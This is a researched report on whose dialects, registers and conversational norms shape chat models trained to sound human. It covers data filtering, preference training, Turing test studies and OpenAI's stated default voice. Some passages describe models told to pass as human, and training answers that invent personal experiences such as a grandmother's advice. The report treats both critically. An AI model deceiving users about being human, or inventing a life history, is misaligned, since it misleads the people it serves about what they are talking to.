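# Whose conversational norms become the default when AI models are tuned to sound human

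## How people's speech varies and how a chat model gets its manner of speaking

Chat models are AI systems that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The companies that build them train them to sound natural and human. But people differ in their grammar, in how they adapt their words to the occasion, and in what they consider a polite or helpful reply, so a model that learns to sound human learns to sound more like some people than others.

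A register is a way of speaking tied to a situation. For example, a customer wants a refund on boots she bought online, though the thirty-day return period ended last week. In the shop's chat window she types "hey, any chance I can still get a refund on these?" and expects a short reply, probably a request for her order number. In a letter to head office she would write "I am writing to ask whether you would consider a refund", and a reply that began with "hey" would seem odd to her. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) describes the tie between register and situation as functional, meaning that a register's features respond to what the situation demands. The chat message can leave things out, but the letter has to explain itself because its reader cannot easily ask a question back.

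Now suppose another customer types into the same window: "The zipper be sticking, and my sister keep telling me to send them back." She is as casual as the first customer, but her grammar is that of African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans. A dialect is a form of a language that belongs to a region or group and has its own regular grammar, vocabulary and often sounds. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes dialect, which depends on who is speaking, from register, which depends on the circumstances. Some linguists call a variety tied to a social group rather than a place a sociolect, a term that also fits AAE. The dialect matters to the refund because "be sticking" means that the zipper sticks regularly. A clerk who read it as a mistake for "is sticking" would record a single incident and miss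 a recurring fault.

Conversational norms are shared expectations about such things as when to speak, how directly to refuse and how much to say. Two customers who share a dialect and a register can still have different norms. One asks outright for a refund, while the other greets the clerk, mentions the zipper and waits for an offer. If the answer is no, the first may be content with "Sorry, the thirty days are up", while the second finds that rude and expects a reason and perhaps a voucher. Norms also often differ between languages. House and Kádár, in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, compare a request in English, which typically uses the verb "can", with its Chinese counterpart, which may be an imperative. A customer who carries the Chinese form over into English ("Refund these boots for me") may sound as if she is giving orders without meaning to.

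In actual speech, the three overlap. The linguist John Rickford notes in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* that AAE features are more common in street conversation than in sermons or writing, and more common among working-class speakers and adolescents than among middle-class and middle-aged speakers. So a developer who steers a model toward formal prose probably also steers it away from AAE, even without considering dialect.

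### Dialects have rules

Many people hear AAE as Standard American English (SAE) with mistakes in it. SAE is the variety that US schools, media and offices treat as correct. Linguists reject the idea that the differences are mistakes. In January 1997, the Linguistic Society of America called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*. The school board of Oakland, California, had just decided to recognize the speech of its Black students and take it into account in teaching them Standard English, and much of the public had responded with scorn. The society added that the line between a language and a dialect is usually social and political. For example, Swedes and Norwegians generally understand each other but are said to speak different languages, while speakers of different Chinese "dialects" may not understand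 each other.

The "be" in the zipper message follows such a rule. The *Survey chapter* on African American English in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures describes it as a habitual marker, placed before a verb or other predicate to show that the event or state recurs. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, and it can be true while Sue is asleep. "Sue singing", without the "be", means that she is singing now. The negative is "Sue don't be singing", the question is "Do Sue be singing?", and "be" cannot move to the front of the question as "is" would.

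The rule also excludes some sentences. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", a remark about where churches usually put them, but reject "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands", because a single pool stays where it was built and its location can't recur. If speakers were just getting "is" wrong, they would have no reason to treat the two sentences differently.

Outsiders can miss these distinctions entirely. Rickford asked 25 white and 25 Black Americans whether the woman in the sentence "She bin married", with stress on "bin", was still married. The sentence means that she is, and has been for a long time. Twenty-three of the Black respondents got this right, compared with eight of the white respondents. The gap is large, and it concerns a basic fact about someone's life, but one sentence tested on fifty people doesn't show how often such misunderstandings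 happen.

### Adjusting to the other person

People also speak differently depending on whom they are talking to. In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles and others began developing a theory of this, now called communication accommodation theory. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) defines its main terms. Convergence is becoming more like the other person, divergence is accentuating the differences, and maintenance is keeping one's own style whatever the other person does. A shop clerk who answers a casual message casually is converging, and one who writes to every customer in the same house style is maintaining.

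People converge to win approval or to be easier to understand. They diverge to mark group membership or keep their distance, and occasionally for tactical reasons, as when a therapist says less so that a patient will say more. They can also misjudge how the other person speaks. Gallois and colleagues describe a 1982 study of pairs with unequal status in which the lower-status speakers talked faster and with a more standard accent, while the higher-status speakers slowed down and became less standard. Both believed they were converging, but objective measures showed their speech moving apart. The lower-status speakers had adjusted to their idea of how important people talk. A chat model adapting to "an AAE speaker" could make the same error.

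Listeners generally like convergence. They respond well when they think the speaker means to be friendly and badly when they suspect mockery, so the same imitation can please one person and insult another. The setting also matters. In a job interview, observers judge a speaker by whether she follows the norms of interviews, not by whether she converges. People also don't often want a perfect match. According to *Interlocutors' Age Impacts Teenagers' Online Writing Style*, which applies the theory to online chats between age groups, the optimal level of similarity seems to vary by person and culture, and exceeding it can come across as parody or condescension.

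Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, an update for the digital age, define over-accommodation as converging more than the other person wants, and under-accommodation as converging less. Both depend on the listener's wishes, so nobody can identify either from a transcript alone. The update cites an experiment in which people rated over-accommodating social robots more favorably than under-accommodating ones, perhaps because the excess looked like effort. This gives some encouragement to designers who would rather err on the side of matching. But over-accommodation in this literature often means slow speech and simple words, and people who accept these from a robot may still object if it imitates their dialect.

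### How a chat model acquires a manner

*Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of accommodation between people and AI, points out that a machine has none of the social motives that accommodation theory attributes to people. Whether a chat model matches its user's way of speaking depends on the text it learned from, the answers its developer rewarded and the instructions it works under. Each of these brings in the language of different people.

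In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, called a corpus, from the ones before it. Sean Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, imagines a corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news stories going back to 1987 and 20% social media posts. A model trained on that mix would mostly learn how people write when they explain something to strangers, and other proportions would give it other habits. Grieve and colleagues argue that every corpus is a sample of some variety of language, even if the developer never considered which one.

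The language in the training data comes from people who publish, mainly on the web, and whose pages pass the developer's filters. Some filters score a page by how closely it resembles reference texts the developer considers high quality, a method that *AboutMe* (2024) examines. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that many of these filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire as the model of good text, and argues that this choice involves a value judgment about language even when developers treat it as routine cleaning. Such filters would score edited prose higher than a transcript of two friends talking.

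In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much AAE this leaves. They ran an automatic classifier over twelve open corpora and found AAE in 0.0009% to 0.18% of documents. The lowest share was in a corpus restricted to educational pages, and the highest was in one with relatively little filtering. Even these figures look too high, because when three AAE-speaking annotators read a sample of the flagged texts from one corpus, they found identifiable AAE features in fewer than half. The share was lowest, at 23%, where the classifier was most confident. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and some texts that did resemble AAE came from companies' social media accounts. The team also tested sixteen filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAE.

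A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any kind of text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Given the refund message, it might produce a second customer's complaint. Developers fix this in post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model is trained on example conversations to produce similar answers. Contractors, the developer's own staff or, often, an earlier model write these answers, usually following written instructions. The examples are far fewer than the web pages used in pretraining, but each one shows the model in the role it will play, so their writers strongly influence how it greets people, apologizes and breaks bad news. When an earlier model wrote the examples, the new one picks up that model's manner. The result is a distinctive way of talking. Grieve and colleagues call the dialogue of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat model, "much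 less diverse and much more artificial than everyday English conversation".

Next comes preference training. Raters, who may again be people or models, see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. They contribute their taste rather than their words. One way to use their choices is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, set so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

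$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a score 2 points higher for A predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the chat model produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The score is still there implicitly, in the ratio between the probability that the model now gives an answer and the probability it gave before:

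$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an apologetic refusal of the refund, 40% prefer a blunt one, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, a model that fits those choices exactly gives the apologetic refusal about 58 times as often as the blunt one, so the blunt refusal makes up far less than 40% of the answers. Real training seldom reaches this exact solution, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

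Raters also choose only between the answers they are shown, so if both are in Standard English, they cannot express a preference for anything else. Messages in dialect are scarce at this stage too. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, searched the preference data of two openly documented models, OLMo-2-7B and Tülu-3, and their software detected dialect features in 0.81% and 0.64% of the prompts. The software tends to detect dialect where there is none in users' messages, so the true shares are probably lower. It would take closer evidence to determine which stage does most to remove dialect from a model's replies. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, finds unequal treatment of dialect at every step from splitting text into fragments onward.

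Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for example whether a sum is right. Nobody's taste in phrasing directly affects that check, but the developer's taste does shape the style guide, a document that describes how the model should sound and may direct the people who write and rate answers. Once the model is in use, the system prompt, a set of instructions it receives before the user's first message, also shapes how it sounds. The shop in the example might write "be warm and conversational". Those words come from a handful of employees and leave nearly all of the phrasing unspecified. The model will produce whatever its training has associated with warmth, perhaps an exclamation mark and an apology, which the customer with the sticking zipper may not find warm.

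How a model speaks, how well it serves a speaker, and how it judges her by her speech are separate matters. A model could answer everyone in the same friendly Standard English and still misread "be sticking", or interpret it correctly and rate the person who typed it lower. All three depend partly on whose language the model was trained on. To make a model sound more like a person, a developer has to measure or reward something, which this report calls the human-likeness target. That target comes from particular people, with their own dialect, registers and ideas about good conversation.

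## What counts as sounding human

The people who shape a human-likeness target include those who judge the answers, those the model has to imitate or outdo, and those who write the model's instructions. Researchers have tested whether strangers mistake a model for a person, trained models on answers labeled "human-like", and asked users in ten countries how human a chatbot seems. Companies write the goal into their product documents, often as a few adjectives. These targets favor different, and occasionally opposite, features.

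### Passing as a person

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, now known as the Turing test. A person exchanges written messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and has to say which is the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) used this game to test large language models, the systems behind today's chat models. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator, who asks the questions, and four as a witness, who tries to come across as human. The interrogator had five minutes and saw both conversations side by side. There were two groups of participants: 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego (average age 21) and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (average age 39).

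Jones and Bergen gave every language model a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background such as recent news. They also gave some models the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona prompt because it performed best of the five prompts they had tested on seven models beforehand. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognize a weak machine. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, and guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

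| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, while Llama won 56% with it and 38% without it. The short instruction already told the models that they were in a Turing test, so the persona mainly added a particular kind of person to imitate. That was enough for GPT-4.5 to beat the real people it competed with in most of its games.

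Interrogators rarely tested intelligence, asking about knowledge or reasoning in 12% of games and making small talk in 61%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27% of reasons), for example that a witness "had a typo". Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of how humans behave, or departs from their idea of AI. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

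A real person can fail this test, and one did each time GPT-4.5 won. Someone who writes to strangers in complete, formal sentences would probably fail more often than most, because many interrogators looked at style and typos, although the experiment did not test this directly.

The persona was close in age to the students, yet it did better with the Prolific workers, who were almost twice as old, so the results don't support the idea that interrogators simply favor people like themselves. The students may have had an advantage because they could test a witness on current slang and campus lunch spots. In both groups, the persona seems to have matched a shared expectation about how an ordinary person types online.

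Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and fifteen-minute games. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Both language models used the persona in every game, so the results confirm that they can pass in longer conversations but don't show how much the persona matters.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the persona in *Inverse Turing Bench*. They gave newer AI models 557 pairs of the original transcripts and asked which conversation in each pair had a human witness. When the machine had a persona, accuracy fell from 96% to 59% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 93% to 58% for GPT-5.5, and from 69% to 40% for the original human interrogators. GPTZero, a commercial detector that works from the statistical probability of the wording, was about as accurate either way. The persona made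 people and chat models more likely to mistake the machine for a human, but it left statistical traces that a detector could still find. Developers who use a model to judge which answers sound human, in order to save money, would therefore probably end up rewarding the same introverted teenager. Hager and colleagues list the lack of variety in the persona as a limitation.

All of this research was done in English, with American students or paid online workers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish. They expected the model to do worse because Finnish makes up much less of the training data than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They also departed from the earlier studies by describing the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asking it to suggest a persona prompt, instead of writing one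 themselves. The prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences incomplete, and avoids lists and "continual friendly validation".

Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each questioning the model and another participant. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance. But with so few judges, the true share of such judges who would be right could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds, so the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine.

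In 23 judgments, the judges explicitly cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The model answered with a colloquial verb form and a missing comma, and the judge took it for the human, who had written in tidy sentences. The model had been explicitly instructed to be casual, while the people had only minimal instructions on how to write, so the comparison partly reflects that difference.

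To explain the American results, Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but are less able to work out what appearing human requires. In the Finnish experiment, however, a newer model wrote its own prompt and passed with it. Its persona resembled the one that Jones and Bergen had chosen by trial, which was young, casual and online. The people who registered for the Finnish experiment were 37 on average, and some were as old as 65. Two prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but neither describes an older person or someone who writes formally.

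Segersven and Henttonen prefer to treat the Turing test as a check on whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world. Sociologists had already used the same format with only human participants. In one study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had difficulty passing as majority Finns. In another test, among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. On this view, "human" in a Turing test always means human by a particular group's standards, so a model that passes with one group may not pass with another.

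In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) narrowed the group to a single person. They built a system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages, and had friends and colleagues question it. The friends picked the system over another friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The design is useful mainly because it requires developers to specify whom the system should imitate, whereas a developer who asks for "a human" gets some kind of person without having to say which.

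### Training on "human-like" answers

Most companies want their chatbot to sound less stiff, without customers mistaking it for an employee. One way to do this is direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers with the more human one marked as preferred. Çalık and Akkuş (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, did this with three small open models and published their prompts, so readers can see exactly where the human-likeness came from.

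Çalık and Akkuş say they lacked high-quality conversations written by people, so they used language models to generate their training data. Llama 3 405B wrote the questions, and the smaller Llama 3 70B answered each one twice. For the preferred answers, they told the 70B model to write "like you're talking to a buddy", with everyday words, contractions and interjections. It was also told to share stories and opinions, make jokes and ask questions back, and it could use emojis. For the rejected answers, they asked for formal, neutral prose without slang or emotion. This produced 10,884 pairs of answers.

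One question in the set asks for a simple explanation of quantum entanglement, a link between particles. The preferred answer calls it a "crazy cool phenomenon" that will blow your mind, and the rejected one opens with a textbook definition. When the question is about meditation tips, the preferred answer expresses sympathy ("I've been there too"), while the rejected one begins with "Good day". In another pair, the preferred answer includes advice supposedly from the model's grandmother, and the rejected one states that a language model has no personal experiences.

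The preferred answers in these pairs have more slang and enthusiasm, but they also claim life experiences that the model never had, and training on them teaches all of these traits together. It also makes many ordinary human styles less likely, such as that of a teacher who explains entanglement soberly or a customer who writes to a shop's head office to ask whether it would consider a refund. The casual answers also represent only some kinds of casual speech. In the sample pairs that Çalık and Akkuş print, the slang comes with standard grammar, so someone who writes "the zipper be sticking" would find little of her own casual English there.

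The method's effect is especially strong when every label favors the same style. In the earlier example of the refused refund, 40% of raters still preferred the blunt answer, so training had a definite ratio to match. Here the casual answer is preferred in every pair, so no finite ratio fits the labels perfectly, and a closer fit always makes the formal answer rarer. In practice, the change stayed limited because Çalık and Akkuş made only one pass through the data and trained a small set of added weights instead of the entire model.

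To find out whether tuning made the models sound more human, Çalık and Akkuş ran an anonymous online vote. Voters saw an answer from a tuned model next to one from the original and picked the more human. They chose the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen almost 90% of the time and the tuned Mistral 80% of the time, over 2,000 votes in all. The voters were mostly high school students, generally not native speakers of English, recruited through online student communities. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected what the voters regarded as human.

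The margin is large, and adult native speakers probably wouldn't reverse it completely. But it is hard to tell what the students based their votes on. The original models tended to insert disclaimers such as "I am just a language model", and a voter could pick the more human answer on that alone. Emojis can't have influenced the votes, because Çalık and Akkuş had removed them from the answers. The questions came from the same process as the training questions, and the prompts behind them asked for a relaxed tone, as if between friends. Someone who asks about a tax deadline might want an answer that sounds human in a different way. Automatic measures such as HumT, which scores how human-like a text's tone is, don't need voters, but their scores depend on the language model that computes them.

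Tuning the models to sound friendlier also made them worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, the tuned Llama and Mistral each scored about 9 points lower than the originals, and Qwen scored 3 points lower. Scores on the other tests, which cover reasoning and knowledge, changed little on average.

### Asking users in ten countries

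Another option is to let users explain what seems human to them. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, did this in two studies with 3,500 people altogether. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to things that are not human. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They used their country's survey language, such as Hindi in India or English in Nigeria, and knew it was a chatbot. Afterwards, they rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike) and described what had made it seem human or not.

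In their descriptions, 32.1% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, 22.5% its response speed and 18.4% its authenticity. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, a soul or warmth. But when a survey question asked them directly, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. People may agree with a word on a list even if it had little influence on their impression, so a company that surveys its users about warmth will probably hear that warmth matters.

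The percentages are rough. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into 38 categories, and the two researchers who checked a sample by hand agreed with each other only weakly, averaging 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because many categories were rare. Different coders could easily change the order of the top three, but the gap between conversation flow and consciousness is too wide to be a result of coding errors. The categories also don't record whether a reaction was favorable. A person who found the replies suspiciously fast and one who found them pleasantly quick both count toward response speed. The study therefore identifies what people paid attention to, but a developer could not use it to decide how fast a human-sounding model should reply.

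The ratings fell into two clusters of countries. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 on average for being humanlike, while the average in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea was 3.29. All the conversations used the same underlying model, GPT-4o. Culture could explain the gap, but so could differences in how people use rating scales or in how well the model handled each language, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that ratings tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but ten countries were too few for the correlation to be statistically significant.

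Americans were in the lower cluster, which is awkward for a simple version of the idea that models learn American habits, since Americans might then be expected to find them the most human. People may be harder to satisfy when a machine imitates something they know well, or ratings of "humanlike" may depend more on general attitudes to technology than on anyone's conversational habits. Either way, a high rating from a group is poor evidence that the model talks the way that group does.

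In the second study, the team made a chatbot more or less humanlike and measured the effects on 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied the chatbot's design and sociability independently, which gave four versions. In the humanlike design, the chatbot used colloquialisms and emojis, varied the length and speed of its replies, and had a human icon and a name, "Alex" or a local equivalent. In the machine-like design, it had a robot icon and replied quickly in a neutral tone. The sociable versions showed warmth and empathy, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task.

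The team drew these features from the first study and from earlier research. Response speed was among the things users mentioned most. Users hardly mentioned warmth, but the team included it because scholars of anthropomorphism consider it important. So even in a study that began by asking users, the team's own idea of a human partner shaped much of the design.

People rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale than the version with neither. The difference was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, so the country-level results don't fully support Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' description of the effect as reliable across countries.

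To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any share to the chatbot. The amount sent was tripled, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. Participants sent practically the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. But they did send the humanlike version more messages, perhaps partly because it also wrote more, though it hadn't been instructed to. This is convenient for companies, since a more human manner keeps people talking even when it doesn't make them trust the system. However, the conversations were short and about nothing important, and the effect on trust might be different when someone asks for medical advice.

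The effects sometimes went in opposite directions in different countries. Brazilians who talked to humanlike versions of the chatbot were more inclined to use it again, see it as a potential friend and say they trusted it. Japanese participants were less inclined to do each of these, but only when the chatbot had the informal design, with emojis, and not the added warmth. This result doesn't show that Japanese users dislike humanlike AI in general. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who know humanlike machines well may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

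These national differences are best treated as leads. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones, and the team calls the comparisons exploratory. They made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. If none of the versions had any effect, about five of these estimates would still look significant by chance. The chatbot's instructions were also in English, so participants chatting in Japanese saw GPT-4o's interpretation of an English request for informality, which may differ from how a friendly Japanese speaker would write to a stranger.

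### What OpenAI asks of its default voice

Most users never take part in an experiment and simply get the default style of a commercial product. For them, the closest thing to a definition of "human" is the developer's stated goals. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies the document by the need for a clear public framework as AI systems become more capable and more widely used. In a post about an earlier revision, OpenAI described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and added that it can be adapted.

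The April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) uses the term "guidelines" for defaults that can be implicitly overridden by contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. This rule could help people whose conversational norms differ from the default, since the model may adjust to them without an explicit request. But most people give cues that are much less clear than a request for a pirate.

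The company also adjusts the default voice often. In November 2025, it updated ChatGPT to be "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several more changes in 2026. On January 22, the default personality became "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone, to make exchanges feel "smoother and more natural". Less than three weeks later, another update made responses "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, OpenAI cut back on caveats, "overly declarative phrasing" and teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In late May, it made the model "more natural in everyday conversations", with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers.

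The positive goals in this list are all comparisons. In the notes, OpenAI describes the new version as more natural than the last one but doesn't say to whom. The complaints are much more specific. Anyone can check whether a reply contains a teaser or a bulleted list, so in practice the updates define a natural voice largely by what OpenAI has removed. The company credits user feedback for the March 3 changes but doesn't describe the users who sent it, and they may differ from those who put up with the tone or stop using the product. Users can choose another tone in the settings, but that doesn't explain why the default is the way it is.

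Emojis show how far such targets can diverge. Çalık and Akkuş permitted them in their human-like answers, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues put them in the humanlike design. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's May 2026 update made ChatGPT's default model more personal and reduced its "gratuitous emoji". These choices are compatible, because an emoji that seems friendly in one message can become tiresome when it appears in every message. But people's expectations may also have shifted, since a feature that chatbots use constantly can become a sign of a chatbot. Jones and Bergen expect the results of Turing tests to change quickly for this reason, and a developer who trains a model on last year's idea of a human voice may find that it now sounds like a machine.

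A company has to be more explicit about which variety of a language it has chosen when its product speaks. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced "more natural accents across languages" for the voice mode, along with new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. A voice that speaks Spanish has to have some accent, and OpenAI named the one it chose. Written replies also have to be in some variety of a language, but a developer can release a chatbot without naming it. When the customer with the sticking zipper writes to a chatbot in African American English, the goal of a warm and natural reply does not settle which English the reply should be in, or whether her grammar should change the default. The model will still answer in some variety, which its training will have determined.

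## Register: which kind of talk is taken as human

The slangy persona that won Turing tests, the "buddy" answers that Çalık and Akkuş trained on and the conversational tone that OpenAI wants for ChatGPT all sound more like speech than edited writing. Speakers of every dialect use this register. But some researchers argue that the register people hear as human reflects the speech of particular groups, especially women. If they are right, a developer who asks only for a friendly tone is also copying how those groups talk.

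### Speech-like and written language

A typed chat message can sound like talk. In *Language of Immediacy*, a translation of their 1985 German essay, Koch and Oesterreicher (2012) separate the medium of a message (sound or writing) from its conception, meaning how far its language resembles typical speech or typical writing. A lecturer speaks but plans the words like prose, while a printed interview keeps much of the character of talk. They rank kinds of language on a scale from an intimate conversation through a private letter and a sermon to an administrative regulation. In what they call the language of immediacy, the partners know each other, share a situation and can interrupt, so they plan little and leave a lot unsaid. In the language of distance, speakers and writers address strangers and have to spell everything out.

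The linguist Douglas Biber measured a similar contrast in 1988 by counting 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from 23 registers and looking for those that tend to occur together. His first dimension runs from "involved" to "informational" language. Contractions, the pronouns "I" and "you", and the omission of "that" raise a text's score, while nouns, prepositions and long words lower it. "I don't think you'll take them back" has two contractions, an "I", a "you" and no "that" after "think". "Acceptance of returns after the expiry of the return period is at the discretion of the store" has seven nouns, five prepositions and no pronouns.

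A computer science lecture, *DL Extended Services* (2004), reproduces Biber's scale. Face-to-face conversation scores about 35, personal letters about 20, prepared speeches slightly above 0, and academic prose and press reports about −15. Letters score higher than speeches even though they are written, which supports Koch and Oesterreicher's distinction. High-scoring registers can still have complex grammar. Biber and Gray (2011), in *Is conversation more grammatically complex than academic writing?*, point out that conversation is more complex than academic writing by the traditional measure, the use of dependent clauses.

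Both schemes describe situations rather than groups of speakers. But Koch and Oesterreicher note that regional dialects and varieties with low social standing are closely tied to spoken language, and Rickford makes a similar point about AAE.

### Scoring a text for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built the automatic score HumT. It compares how probable a text $s$ is as the words of a person and as the words of a thing:

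$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

The probabilities come from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Cheng and colleagues use only the first 300 characters of each text and average over 100 runs to reduce noise.

The text "Hello!" gets a positive score. People say hello far more often than things do in the writing that GPT-2 learned from, so the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom. "You can call me Claude" also gets a positive score, although only a machine is likely to say it. Computer code gets a negative score.

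To check the HumT score, Cheng and colleagues asked four students to label 60 chat model answers and 60 web texts as coming from a "humanlike" or "non-humanlike" entity. The students mostly agreed with one another, and the texts they labeled humanlike had higher scores on average. HumT therefore matches an impression these students shared, but there were only four of them and they already knew the project.

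The HumT score rises with pronouns (especially "I") and warm words, and it falls with long words, long sentences and analytical language. This pattern is close to Biber's first dimension, and Cheng and colleagues cite both Biber and Koch and Oesterreicher as the theory behind the score. When people and models answered the same prompts, the people's answers scored higher. But ordinary web pages, most of them written by people, scored lower than the models' answers. For example, a person's article about the Korean War scores lower than a chatbot's greeting. HumT measures whether a text sounds like an individual talking, which is only one of the ways people use language.

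Cheng and colleagues then put other phrases into the same formula to measure how a text's speaker comes across socially, and they call these scores SocioT. The table's last column gives each score's correlation with HumT in chat models' answers, where 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| SocioT score | Phrases that raise it | Phrases that lower it | Correlation with HumT |
|---|---|---|---|
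| Social closeness | "My friend said", "My wife said" | "The stranger said" | 0.87 |
| Status | "He commanded", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He asked" | −0.80 |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" | 0.47 |
| Warmth | "The friend said", "The mentor said" | "The enemy said", "The dictator said" | 0.45 |

They see two dangers in these correlations. A model that sounds close and warm may lead people to rely on it too much, and one that sounds both feminine and subordinate may reinforce the old association between the two.

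The status score is the weakest part of this. Because "he asked" counts as low status, GPT-2 will tend to give a low score to anything phrased as a question. Cheng and colleagues' examples of low-status texts include "What is cryptography?", which a professor could ask as easily as a student. Chat models often ask users how they can help, so these questions probably account for part of the −0.80. HumT and the femininity score are also not independent measurements, since both use "she said". This doesn't necessarily inflate their correlation, because "he said" raises HumT and lowers femininity.

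### Which answers raters preferred

Cheng and colleagues found that the answers people preferred had lower HumT scores on average in each of five datasets, although developers often assume that users like a human tone. The datasets contain more than 400,000 examples in all, in which someone had chosen between two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answers were also more distant, less warm, less feminine and higher in status according to SocioT.

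The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chat models and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, where the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception, as might be expected, since the less human-like alternative to "Hi! How can I help you?" is "State your query." There the preferred answers were 3% more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant.

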